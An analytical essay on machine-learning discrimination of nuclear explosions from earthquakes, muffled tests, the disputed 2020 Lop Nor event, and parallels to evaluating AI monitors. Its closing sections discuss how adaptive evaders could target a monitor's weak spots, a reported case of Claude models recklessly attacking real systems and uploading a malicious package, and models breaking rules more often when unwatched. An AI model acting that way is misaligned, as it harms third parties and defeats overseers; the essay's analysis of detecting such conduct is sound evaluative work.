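Most recent learned discriminators are neural networks. Their builders collect recordings of known earthquakes and explosions, filter out the frequencies they don't need, and cut each recording to a fixed length that includes the first waves. The network converts a recording into a probability that it came from an explosion. A training program compares this probability with the correct label, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for the whole collection many times.

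The builders usually split the recordings into three sets. They fit the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose which version to keep, and use the test set only at the end. The chosen version's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because the builders picked the version that did best on the validation set.

The most common score is accuracy, the share of recordings that the network labels correctly. It can mislead when one kind of event is much rarer than the other. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors*, a conference abstract, describes a training set with 149,326 earthquake recordings and 3,523 recordings of nuclear explosions. A program that labeled every recording an earthquake would be 97.7 percent accurate but miss every nuclear explosion.

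Researchers often avoid this problem by using equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions, or by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen explosion scores higher than a randomly chosen earthquake. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Neither method accounts for the base rate. In the earlier example, with one hidden test among 7,500 earthquakes, the detector has an AUC of about 0.99, but almost all of its alarms are false.

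*Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, an early poster from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that its network did well on events of interest but was not accurate enough to handle millions of recordings a day. The reason it gives is that "false positives are mere annoyances, but false negatives are unacceptable", though false positives also become a problem at that volume.

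### Scores on real nuclear tests

Seismologists have trained neural networks on nuclear tests since at least 1990. A 1990 network correctly separated old Nevada tests from earthquakes 97 percent of the time, according to *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022). That network learned from features that seismologists had chosen, but newer ones can find their own features directly in the recorded waves.

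*Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Barama, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to sort P-wave recordings into earthquakes, nuclear explosions and noise. The network found over 95 percent of the signals in the validation set. The researchers then tried it on North Korea's nuclear tests, which they had kept out of training, and called the results promising.

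The North Korean recordings were a harder and more informative test than the validation set because the network had never seen a recording from that site. But North Korea has carried out only six nuclear tests. If we treat them as six independent trials, even a perfect result would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Because all six took place at the same site, they are also less informative than six tests at different sites would be. Recording the same six explosions at hundreds of stations helps much less than recording more explosions would.

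Two years later, Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, reported around 90 percent accuracy for a version of the network adapted to stations roughly 550 to 2,200 km from the source. Recordings at these distances vary more than those from further away, which reduced the network's accuracy somewhat. Countries repeatedly tested nuclear weapons at the same few sites, so a network might score well by recognising the site. Barama and Kong therefore split the training and test data more strictly than before, by the location or nuclear test the recordings came from. They concluded that the network still worked well for explosions at new locations.

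The fall from over 95 to about 90 percent doesn't measure the effect of the stricter split, because the distances changed as well. Adding features chosen by seismologists, such as the direction of first motion and how quickly the P-wave dies away, brought what the researchers call incremental improvements.

Barama and Kong (2025) also presented a talk at the same conference on the weak points of the approach, *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*. One aim was to analyse unusual explosions that could confuse the network. This is useful because average accuracy gives little information about which explosions the network misses. A monitor would learn more from a list of the confusing explosions, with a miss rate for each kind, than from another percentage point of average accuracy. Barama and Kong still expect such classifiers to become robust tools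 for monitoring. However, results on explosions that are unusual by accident are only a rough guide to how the network would handle explosions that somebody has disguised.

### A high score on quarry blasts

Other researchers train detectors on industrial blasts, which are far more plentiful than nuclear tests. In *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026) trained a network on 9,000 recordings of earthquakes, blasts and noise from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The network correctly classified 97.56 percent of 900 other recordings from the same collection, 300 of each kind.

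The network classified all 300 noise recordings correctly, which raises its average accuracy. It missed 12 of the 300 blasts, a miss rate of 4 percent, calling nine of them earthquakes and three noise. It also called eight of the 300 earthquakes blasts, a false alarm rate of 2.7 percent. Because the test included only 300 blasts, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 percent.

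Those figures apply to small earthquakes, mostly of magnitude 1 to 2, and ordinary blasts in one region. Such data are partly relevant to detecting hidden tests, because a muffled test would probably also be a small event. But quarries and mines usually fire many charges in sequence, and the network has never been tested on a nuclear explosion, muffled or not.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested a conventional method based on the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength. It was only 45 percent accurate, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three classes. But they applied one fixed threshold to recordings from single stations, and seismologists get much better results by averaging the ratio over many stations. Their neural network also had the large advantage of training on thousands of examples from the region where they tested it, and that advantage may disappear elsewhere.

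### Moving to a new region

Kong and colleagues used recordings from four American experiments, in Nevada, in Wyoming, around Mount St. Helens in Washington, and near the Salton Sea in California. In each, researchers had set off single chemical explosions underground at known times and places. There were only 90 explosions, but many stations recorded each one, and Kong's team made 21 copies of every recording, each starting at a slightly different moment. This gave them 178,059 explosion examples, or nearly 2,000 per explosion.

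The study compared three detectors: a neural network that received only the recorded waves, a small network that received only the P/S ratio, and a combination of the two. The first test split the recordings from three of the regions at random into training and test sets, so recordings of the same explosion could end up in both. The AUC was 0.99 for both the wave network and the combination, and 0.872 for the P/S network.

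In the second test, they trained the detectors on three regions and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each region had been left out of training once. The waves-only network did much worse than in the first test, while the P/S detector lost only a little accuracy. The combination lost a good deal of accuracy but still did better than either of the others in every region.

The first result alone would have suggested that the P/S ratio added nothing. The researchers saw its value only when they changed the region. This matters because a global monitor will constantly work in regions where its builders have few or no labelled explosions.

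Networks that only have to detect earthquakes, a simpler task, have the same problem. *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches*, a conference presentation, tested several designs on regions left out of their training. The networks worked well across different distances but did not generalize to new regions. There, a simple classic rule could do better, which raises an alarm when the latest shaking is much stronger than the average over a longer period.

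Even a change of sensor can make a detector's test score unreliable. At Idaho National Laboratory, researchers trained detectors to recognise the sound and vibration of a machine that chops up nuclear fuel, using three sensors installed nearby. This task differs from telling explosions from earthquakes, but it isolates the problem well. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* reports that when the test data came from the same sensor as the training data, 93 percent of the best detector's alarms were correct (its precision), and it missed 8 percent of what it should have detected.

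When the data came from a different sensor on the same type of equipment, precision fell to between 53 and 69 percent, and the miss rate rose to between 14 and 47 percent. If the machine was running in half of the test recordings, random alarms would have had a precision of 50 percent. The researchers had also tried a type of network designed specifically for moving between datasets. Nobody was trying to fool the detector, for example by running the machine more quietly.

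### Why a physical feature travels better

A neural network in training will use any pattern that separates its examples. Some of these patterns come from the way an explosion releases energy, but others come from the local rock or the stations. Kong and colleagues warn that a network may even learn where or when the events happened. If all the explosions in the training data came from one valley, the network can score well by recognising waves that have crossed that valley, but this pattern won't help it identify explosions in another region.

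The P/S ratio also depends partly on the local rock, but it reflects a difference between explosions and earthquakes that exists everywhere. Supplying it as a separate input gives the network a feature that still works when the local patterns fail. The waves already contain the information needed to calculate the ratio, so the improvement shows that the network had not fully learned to use that information.

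Kong and colleagues also examined which parts of the recordings influenced the network most. For earthquakes, these were mainly the P-waves, the S-waves and the interval between them. For explosions at short distances, the P-waves mattered most. The network relied on high-frequency P-waves and lower-frequency S-waves. Although seismologists use the same waves, the network still did much worse in a new region, so a plausible explanation of its decisions is not evidence that they will be accurate elsewhere.

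Adding physics does not always help much. When Kong and colleagues also supplied the comparison of strength-based and duration-based magnitudes, the overall improvement over the P/S ratio was negligible. Srivastava and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the physics is added. A network with physical measurements built into its design scored 97.56 percent, compared with 95 percent for one without them, but a network that learned physics through penalties during training scored only 92 percent.

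Faint signals are a more serious limit. Kong and colleagues accepted a P/S ratio only if the signal was more than twice as strong as the noise. When there is no usable ratio, they suggest relying on the network that uses only the waves. This is reasonable for an ordinary earthquake with a missing measurement, but for a muffled test it would mean relying on the part of the detector that adapts worst to new places when the evader has also made the signal hardest to read.

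### The missing examples

Only three nuclear tests in cavities, including Sterling and Azgir, have featured much in the debate about muffling. That is far too few to train a network, let alone test it on others. No published study appears to have scored a learned discriminator on real, deliberately disguised explosions, so the scores of 90 to 99 percent seem to come from explosions that nobody was trying to hide.

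The usual ways of cleaning data widen the gap. *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, an earlier version of the paper by Barama and colleagues, reports excluding noisy recordings because they made the network perform worse, even though this left less training data. Srivastava and colleagues kept only recordings whose signal was at least 10 decibels above the noise, or about three times its amplitude. Their network's errors were still concentrated among the weakest of these, between 10 and 15 decibels.

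Most of the earthquake recordings the researchers selected had signals 10 to 30 decibels above the noise. Muffling that weakens waves 70-fold, as at Sterling, would lower a signal by about 37 decibels, so even a 30-decibel signal would fall below the noise. Seismologists calculate a smaller reduction at high frequencies, about 15-fold, but that would still leave the signal at 6 or 7 decibels, too faint for the researchers to have kept. Excluding poor recordings makes sense when training a network, but it removes many of the signals most like those a successful evader would produce.

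Researchers fill the gap with two kinds of substitute, one of which is chemical explosions. Barama and colleagues tried their network on chemical explosions in Nevada to see whether they could stand in for nuclear ones. NORSAR recorded chemical explosions in underground cavities in the Kopparberg region of Sweden to predict how much a cavity weakens the signal. These were real muffled explosions, but NORSAR did not record them to test a learned detector.

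The other substitute is simulation. *Guided Neural Networks for Emplacement Classification and Events Discrimination* (2023) used 48,000 artificial explosion signals for granite, shale and other rocks. A simulation can supply as many labelled examples as needed, including at yields and in rocks that nobody has tested. But it can include only the effects its builders know how to model, and models overestimated the muffling at both Sterling and Azgir. A detector trained on a simulation that overestimates muffling may learn the same error.

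*Exploring deep learning methods for characterizing near-source characteristics of buried explosions* comes closest to testing a network on disguised explosions. Harding, Preston and Eliassi simulated 551 chemical explosions, some in cavities and others packed into the ground, and trained networks to tell the two apart. The preliminary results were promising, even when the networks received only the lower frequencies that real stations are more likely to record. The researchers also checked the networks against recordings of real explosions.

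However, all the real explosions in that check were packed, so a program that answered "packed" every time would have passed. The check therefore didn't measure how often the networks would miss a real explosion in a cavity. Harding and colleagues also gave the networks only explosions, while a monitor must first pick out the explosion from earthquakes, mine blasts and noise.

Labels can be wrong even for undisguised explosions. During the experiment near the Salton Sea, the US Geological Survey catalogued 76 earthquakes in the area. According to Kong and colleagues, six of them were explosions from the experiment. Researchers caught the mistake because they had a record of when and where each charge was fired. If a secret test were catalogued as an earthquake, they would have no such record to correct the label, and the next detector to use that catalogue would be trained on the test as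 an example of an earthquake.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

The chemical explosion that the United States set off in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026, to improve the detection of muffled tests, might supply some of the missing data. NNSA recorded it with seismometers and other motion sensors, microphones for low-frequency sound, electromagnetic sensors and weather instruments. Researchers also released radioactive tracers and took samples to look for them, so the data could help them study gas leaks, which are a problem for evaders and cannot be seen in seismic recordings.

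The experiment also had a political purpose. NNSA linked it to a muffled test that China allegedly conducted in 2020, and its administrator declared, "You cannot evade American innovation." The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". NNSA's announcement gives neither the size of the explosion nor any measurements, so it is not yet evidence that detectors have improved.

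NNSA plans to use the data both to check scientific models and to refine detection algorithms. These uses can conflict, because once builders have tuned a detector on the recordings, they can no longer use the same recordings as an independent test of it. They would learn more by first running their existing detectors, unchanged, on the new data and publishing the scores. They would also need to count an explosion recorded by a hundred sensors as a single explosion in one kind of rock.

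### AI monitors and invented misbehaviour

Companies that build AI monitors face a similar shortage. They have some records of real incidents, but few involve a system deliberately hiding serious misbehaviour. Evaluators therefore invent as many cases as they need, but it is hard to know whether these resemble what a misbehaving system would do.

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), the paper behind a November result from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the same monitor missed between 0.5 and 23.0 percent of forbidden acts, depending on how the researchers produced the test cases.

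Out of 1,000 forbidden acts, a detector would miss five at the lower rate of 0.5 percent and 230 at the higher rate of 23 percent. More testing of the same kind would not settle which rate to believe, because each can be correct for its own set of cases. To conclude that the real miss rate is close to 0.5 percent, a developer has to argue that the cases behind that figure are more realistic. The paper finds that strong, explicit arguments of this sort are lacking, although many AI companies already publish results from such tests.

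Invented cases may contain artificial signs that affect the monitor's judgement, or lack important features of real incidents. A monitor might then catch an invented violation because of something that would be absent in real use, or miss one that no real system would commit in that form. The 23 percent figure is therefore no more certain to be correct than the 0.5 percent figure.

Seismologists have a physical reason to think that a chemical explosion resembles a nuclear one, since both push the rock outward, and they know some of the ways the two differ. There is no comparable theory of how an invented violation by an AI system relates to a real one.

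### What a low miss rate can support

If a monitor catches all of 1,000 independent test cases, its evaluators can be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 0.3 percent of further cases produced in the same way. But if the 1,000 cases are small variations on ten stories, and the monitor tends to catch or miss all the variations on a story together, the test is closer to ten cases than to 1,000. With ten catches out of ten, the evaluators could be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 26 percent. The same caution applies to the 178,059 examples from 90 explosions, because examples from one explosion may also be caught or missed together.

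The miss rate in use also depends on how often each kind of violation occurs:

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …,

where m₁ is the monitor's miss rate for the first kind of violation, w₁ is that kind's share of all violations, and so on. Testing can measure the m's. The w's depend on what the watched party does. The table assumes, for illustration, that real violations are a mixture of two kinds, one that the monitor misses 0.5 percent of the time and one that it misses 23 percent of the time.

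| Share of violations of the harder kind | Overall miss rate | Misses per 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 10% | 2.75% | about 28 |
| 50% | 11.75% | about 118 |
| 100% | 23% | 230 |

If violations are accidents, the shares may stay fairly steady, and a developer can estimate them from past incidents. An adaptive evader that knows which kind the monitor handles badly will choose that kind more often, which moves the result towards the bottom row. That row is not an upper limit, because the monitor may miss some untested kinds of violation even more often. However, the evader may not know about the weakness or be able to use it.

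A low miss rate is still useful evidence that the monitor can recognise at least some violations, which not every monitor can. If the evaluators keep the test cases fixed, they can also use the miss rate to check whether an update has made the monitor worse at catching those cases. A low miss rate can support a claim of safety if the developer has separate grounds for thinking that real violations would be no harder to catch than the test cases. Without those grounds, a miss rate of 0.5 percent describes only the monitor's performance on one set of cases, and the developer should report the results for the harder sets beside it.

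Developers can better estimate how a monitor will handle unfamiliar violations by using the harder of Kong and colleagues' two tests. They can leave out a whole kind of misbehaviour while building the monitor, rather than a random selection of cases, and then score it on that kind. Records of real incidents are especially valuable for this because no evaluator designed them. But each set works as an unseen test only once, because after developers change the monitor in response to the result, a better score on the same cases may mean only that the monitor now fits them.

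## What an alarm or a doubtful event can prove

In 1959 Carl Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. A few months earlier, the Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100 worldwide. According to Richards and Zavales, by the early 1970s it was clear that the number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero.

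Romney got three things wrong, and each error made a test ban look harder to police. He overestimated the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more by a factor of nearly three. He thought the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to about magnitude 4 to 4.5, while a modern network with fewer stations reaches 3 to 3.5. He also apparently used the formula

magnitude = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

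which gives 4.37 for a 5-kiloton explosion. The later line for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives 4.97, a signal about four times as strong. Romney was therefore comparing Soviet tests with earthquakes that were too small, and small earthquakes are much more common.

Correcting the earthquake count and the formula would cut Romney's total to about a ninth, if earthquakes become more common at lower magnitudes at the same rate as on Soviet land. That would still leave 11 to 55 doubtful events a year in the Soviet Union and China. The rest of the drop in doubtful events came later, when seismologists learned to identify more of them by comparing surface waves with body waves.

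The testimony rested on little data. The United States had set off eight underground explosions in an October 1958 series, but only two, Blanca and Logan, gave enough seismic data to judge a monitoring network. American estimates of how many shallow earthquakes the Soviet Union had each year used records from only 1932 and 1936. When researchers used better records in 1962, the estimate for magnitude 4 and above fell from 600 to about 170.

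Soviet scientists raised one good objection at the time. The American averages included stations about 1,000 to 2,000 km from the explosions, where waves are unusually weak because of how the Earth's interior bends them. Including these stations lowered the explosions' magnitudes and so increased the number of earthquakes that seemed comparable. But the Soviet side also refused to consider the new data, on the grounds that the seismometers were not the type specified in Geneva. The Americans replied that their seismometers had done better than the specified type in a study of small chemical explosions.

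American suspicion could be just as unhelpful. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The report was an early clue that the same magnitude could mean different yields in different places. Albert Latter rejected it because the Soviet Union had given no "confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of around 4.5, so the Soviet claim was probably true. The missing details were a fair reason to ask for more evidence, but they didn't show that the claim was false.

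### Soviet tests that looked too big

By the 1970s seismologists could easily recognise large Soviet tests, and the dispute was now about how large they were. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons, and American analysts had to estimate yields from seismic magnitudes. A given magnitude means a much smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, a difference that Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Yield estimates based on Nevada tests were therefore too high for Soviet tests.

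In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction that lowered estimates of Soviet test yields. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objects that tests which had looked like about 300 kilotons, a clear violation, now counted as compliant, and argues that the pattern of Soviet testing strongly suggested real violations. The correction was in the right direction, though it was reasonable to be wary of one that removed an awkward accusation. On the lines that Richards and Zavales give for converting magnitude to yield, a magnitude of 5.93 means 300 kilotons in Nevada but about 93 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Sykes, in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), also concluded that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields, and that compliance with the limits had restrained Soviet warhead development.

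Magnitudes alone could not end the argument, because a large violation in rock like Nevada's and a legal test in rock like Kazakhstan's would produce the same magnitude. The Americans needed a Soviet explosion whose yield they had measured by another method. Meanwhile the treaty remained in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon puts it in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, states that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification, and describes CORRTEX as the alternative the government seized upon.

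CORRTEX estimates an explosion's yield from measurements made close to it. Lamb explains that the shock wave from a bigger explosion starts out faster, so its early speed reveals the yield. Operators lower a cable into a hole near the device, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it advances. They continually measure how much of the cable is left to work out how far the shock has travelled at each moment.

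In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one explosion at each other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. American seismologists then had both a magnitude and an independently measured yield for the Kazakhstan explosion. For a hypothetical yield of 100 kilotons, the Nevada line predicts a magnitude of 5.54 and the Kazakhstan line 5.95. An error of a factor of two in the yield would shift the predicted magnitude by only about 0.23, so even one explosion could show which line was closer.

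Because the Americans had taken the measurement themselves, they no longer had to decide whether to believe a Soviet figure, as Latter had in 1960. One explosion could calibrate only the rock around that site, but most of the disputed tests had taken place there. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some older tests at the site, which gave seismologists more points to check.

The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it. Van der Vink and Paine write that the negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. They accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in American monitoring and then treating that uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismology.

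### Doubtful events since 1960

Doubtful events have been far rarer than Romney feared. Sykes reviewed 72 questionable events since 1960, or little more than one a year. Such a review is better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because it can include only events that somebody noticed.

The Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test, on 11 October 1961, went largely unnoticed even though instruments recorded it. Richards and Zavales report that it had a magnitude of about 4.8, and that six stations in a new American network and one in Sweden detected it. Seismologists apparently identified it as nuclear, but few people heard about it. When the United States announced a Soviet underground test the following February, supporters of a test ban praised how quickly it had been identified, and most people thought it was the first Soviet underground test. Lists of Soviet tests did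 not generally include the 1961 test until the 1980s.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The most prominent recent dispute is about China's test site at Lop Nor. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests because it knew they broke its test-ban commitments, and that it was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the comprehensive treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

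China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation. Both governments therefore had an interest in how people interpreted the evidence.

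On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details that others could check. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He declined to give a yield or to say whether the government had other intelligence.

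The treaty organisation made two statements that can both be true, although they may seem contradictory. On 6 February Floyd said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from "this data alone". The network recorded the events, but not clearly enough to show whether a nuclear explosion caused them.

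On 6 February Floyd described 500 tonnes as the size of explosion that the network could detect, but on 17 February as the size it could identify. The later wording fits the case better, because the network had detected two events far below that size.

A magnitude of 2.75 is not enough to tell whether an event was an explosion or, if it was, how powerful. The table is based on the National Academy of Sciences' approximate yields for small explosions in hard rock, and on the assumption that the apparent yield of a muffled explosion is its true yield divided by the decoupling factor.

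| What might have caused the signal | Yield |
|---|---|
| A small earthquake | None |
| An unmuffled explosion in hard rock | About 17 tons |
| An explosion muffled 20-fold | About 350 tons |
| An explosion muffled 40-fold | About 700 tons |
| An explosion muffled 70-fold | About 1,200 tons |

Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, gave NPR a similar range, from tens of tons without muffling to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. The highest figure in the table is probably too high for Lop Nor, because it uses a muffling factor of 70, which is for explosions in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the area as geologically suited to muffling because of its salt lake. But Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock, where the National Academies expect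 a factor of only 20 to 40.

### What other analysts found

The best seismic evidence for an explosion is that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves. NORSAR reported this on 19 February, but cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good station. It could not determine exactly where the event happened, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

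The American, Norwegian and CTBTO analysts seem to have interpreted much the same recording, so their agreement that there was a signal adds little to the evidence about its cause. According to ThePrint, the station in Kazakhstan, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's own network, and Floyd said it had recorded the two events. NORSAR's Dando described the signal as weak and recorded at a single station.

The two events, 12 seconds apart, are hard to reconcile with Yeaw's "a singular explosion". Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that two such jolts could come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates for the events are about 59 km apart, which is too far for one cavity if the coordinates are accurate. But locations for such weak events can be badly wrong, so the distance doesn't rule out a single source. A collapse would still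 be surprising after a well-muffled test, because the cavity walls should spring back.

Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving visible signs. They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found nothing at Lop Nor on the day of the disputed signal. The catalogues did list a magnitude 4.1 event, but it was about 200 km away and 80 minutes after the signal.

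In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) looked for events that the CTBTO's routine analysis had missed. The method uses the recording of a known event as a template and searches the same station's continuous recording for stretches with a similar shape. This can reveal signals too faint for a detector that responds only to a sudden rise in strength. Kitov then combined matches from different stations if their timing fitted a common source.

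Using 76 templates, Kitov found 30 events in a large region around Lop Nor over three days: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. Two-thirds happened between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, and Kitov thinks most were probably mining blasts or other industrial activity. The search was automatic, and analysts have not yet checked its results. It shows that small events were common in the region and that 22 June was no busier than the day before, but it does not single out the 09:18 signal or establish its cause.

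Kitov also writes, wrongly, that muffling hid the Soviet Union's 1976 Azgir test from seismologists abroad. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. The mistake doesn't affect the search for small events, but it makes muffling seem more successful than it has been.

No later finding has settled the matter. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the United States and China had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal amid doubts about its compliance. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that China had suggested visits to each other's nuclear sites. The talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Visits to laboratories might build trust, but they would not show whether there is a cavity under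 Lop Nor.

### How suspicion changes the conclusion

People can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same signal if they started with different suspicions. Suppose, to take invented rates, that a single station measures an explosion-like ratio of P-waves to S-waves for 90 percent of small explosions and 10 percent of small earthquakes. Such a ratio multiplies each person's initial odds of an explosion by 0.9/0.1, or nine.

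| Chance of an explosion before the measurement | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |

An analyst with good secret intelligence might reasonably start in the bottom row, while one who knew only that small earthquakes are common would start near the top. Information that Yeaw did not release could therefore justify his confidence. But outsiders can't check that information, and his confidence alone gives them no reason to adopt his starting point.

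New construction at Lop Nor makes it more likely that China is doing some kind of weapons research, but it is weaker evidence that China has set off a nuclear explosion. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told NPR that satellite images show expanded facilities and at least one new tunnel, and that he takes the American claims seriously. But the treaty allows subcritical tests, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and these need tunnels too. Arms Control Wonk (2009) interpreted earlier construction at the site as strong evidence of subcritical tests.

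The strength of the evidence also depends on how analysts found the signal. If they searched the records around Lop Nor for anything that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found something even if China had not tested. In the illustration, 20 small earthquakes would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one with an explosion-like ratio. The signal would be much stronger evidence if analysts had a tip about 22 June before they found it.

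The US government has not publicly explained why it picked out this event. In a column for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), Lori Dengler guesses that AI is one reason the event re-emerged as a possible test. If a learned detector did pick it out, people would need to know how many other events it was run on and what data it was trained on. Dengler counts ten documented tests at Lop Nor from 1990 to 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as strong as the 2020 signal, so the old tests would be poor training examples for recognising it.

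### Why a claim of successful evasion is hard to refute

A successful evasion would leave little evidence, so a lack of evidence does little to refute the claim that one took place. Suppose that satellite images reveal 20 percent of muffled tests and show misleading changes in 5 percent of periods without a test. If someone thought there was a 50 percent chance of a test, images showing no change should lower that to about 46 percent. If the accuser insists that the evader hid everything perfectly, those images should not change the estimate.

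The accused government, China, cannot prove from a few seismograms that it did not test. Opening the whole site might expose secrets unrelated to any violation, so refusing to open it would be weak evidence of guilt. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it comes into force. Even then, inspectors would need to arrive soon after the event, because much of the radioactive xenon from a test decays within weeks. The United States did not publicly name the date of the alleged test until more than five years afterward.

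An accuser can make such a claim easier to test by giving specific details. The time and magnitude Yeaw gave let other seismologists find the signal and question his interpretation. An exact location, an estimated yield and the type of rock would allow more checks and might show where inspectors should look for a cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez propose visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, which could produce better evidence than more argument about the same recording. The 1988 experiment succeeded largely because both sides agreed to a new measurement.

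Even proof of a nuclear explosion might leave its purpose in doubt. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China could have carried out a safety test that accidentally produced a nuclear yield. A U.S. safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Investigators cannot tell from a seismogram whether an explosion was an accident or a planned test, so they also have to look for signs of preparation. A large cavity dug beforehand, for example, would be strong evidence of an intention to hide something.

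### Concealment and recklessness in AI systems

AI developers face the same question about intent. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a review of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

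Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. These findings are compatible, because a model can do serious harm without trying to hide it. The false instructions make the break-ins more understandable, but they don't fully excuse a model that had good evidence that they were false.

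Investigators can start to tell concealment from error by checking what the model had seen before it acted. If nothing indicated that the targets were real, the attack looks like a mistake caused by the testers. If the model saw evidence that they were real and dismissed it on poor grounds, the attack is better described as reckless. Neither finding shows that the model wanted to avoid detection.

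Steps that help hide an act but do nothing for the task are better evidence of concealment, as a specially dug cavity would be in a nuclear test. A model's false account of what it did is also relevant, but models sometimes misdescribe their work by accident, so investigators should check whether the errors consistently hide violations. If a model leaves out harmless steps as often as forbidden ones, its reports are unreliable but probably not deceptive. If it reports nearly everything except the forbidden steps, carelessness is a much less likely explanation.

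### What investigators can repeat

Seismologists cannot rerun the events of 22 June 2020 with more stations in place, but investigators of an AI system can often restore the situation just before an incident and run it hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. For example, they can remove the instruction about a simulation, or add clearer evidence that the targets are real, and see whether the model still attacks.

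Testers can also change what the model believes about monitoring. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 60 of 200 runs when it thinks nobody will review its actions, and in 10 of 200 when it expects a review. Chance could hardly explain a difference this large, so the model's belief about being watched must have affected its behaviour. If the counts were 44 and 40 instead, there would be no good evidence of such an effect.

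Even the larger difference would not prove concealment, because the mention of a review might make the model more careful. Investigators would need to check whether the model also left violations out of its reports or made them harder to find in other ways. A rerun can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. A single incident may have depended on a rare random choice that does not recur in a few hundred runs.

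Investigators can also read the logs, any reasoning text and the numbers inside the network. This gives them far more evidence than one weak seismic recording, but they have to interpret all of it. Reasoning text that never mentions concealment is only moderately reassuring when models can do a good deal of thinking without writing it down.

The value of Anthropic's finding depends partly on how likely its investigators were to notice concealment. Suppose an incident initially had a 20 percent chance of involving concealment. If the investigators would find it 75 percent of the time when it was present, finding none lowers the chance to about 6 percent. If they would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 15 percent.

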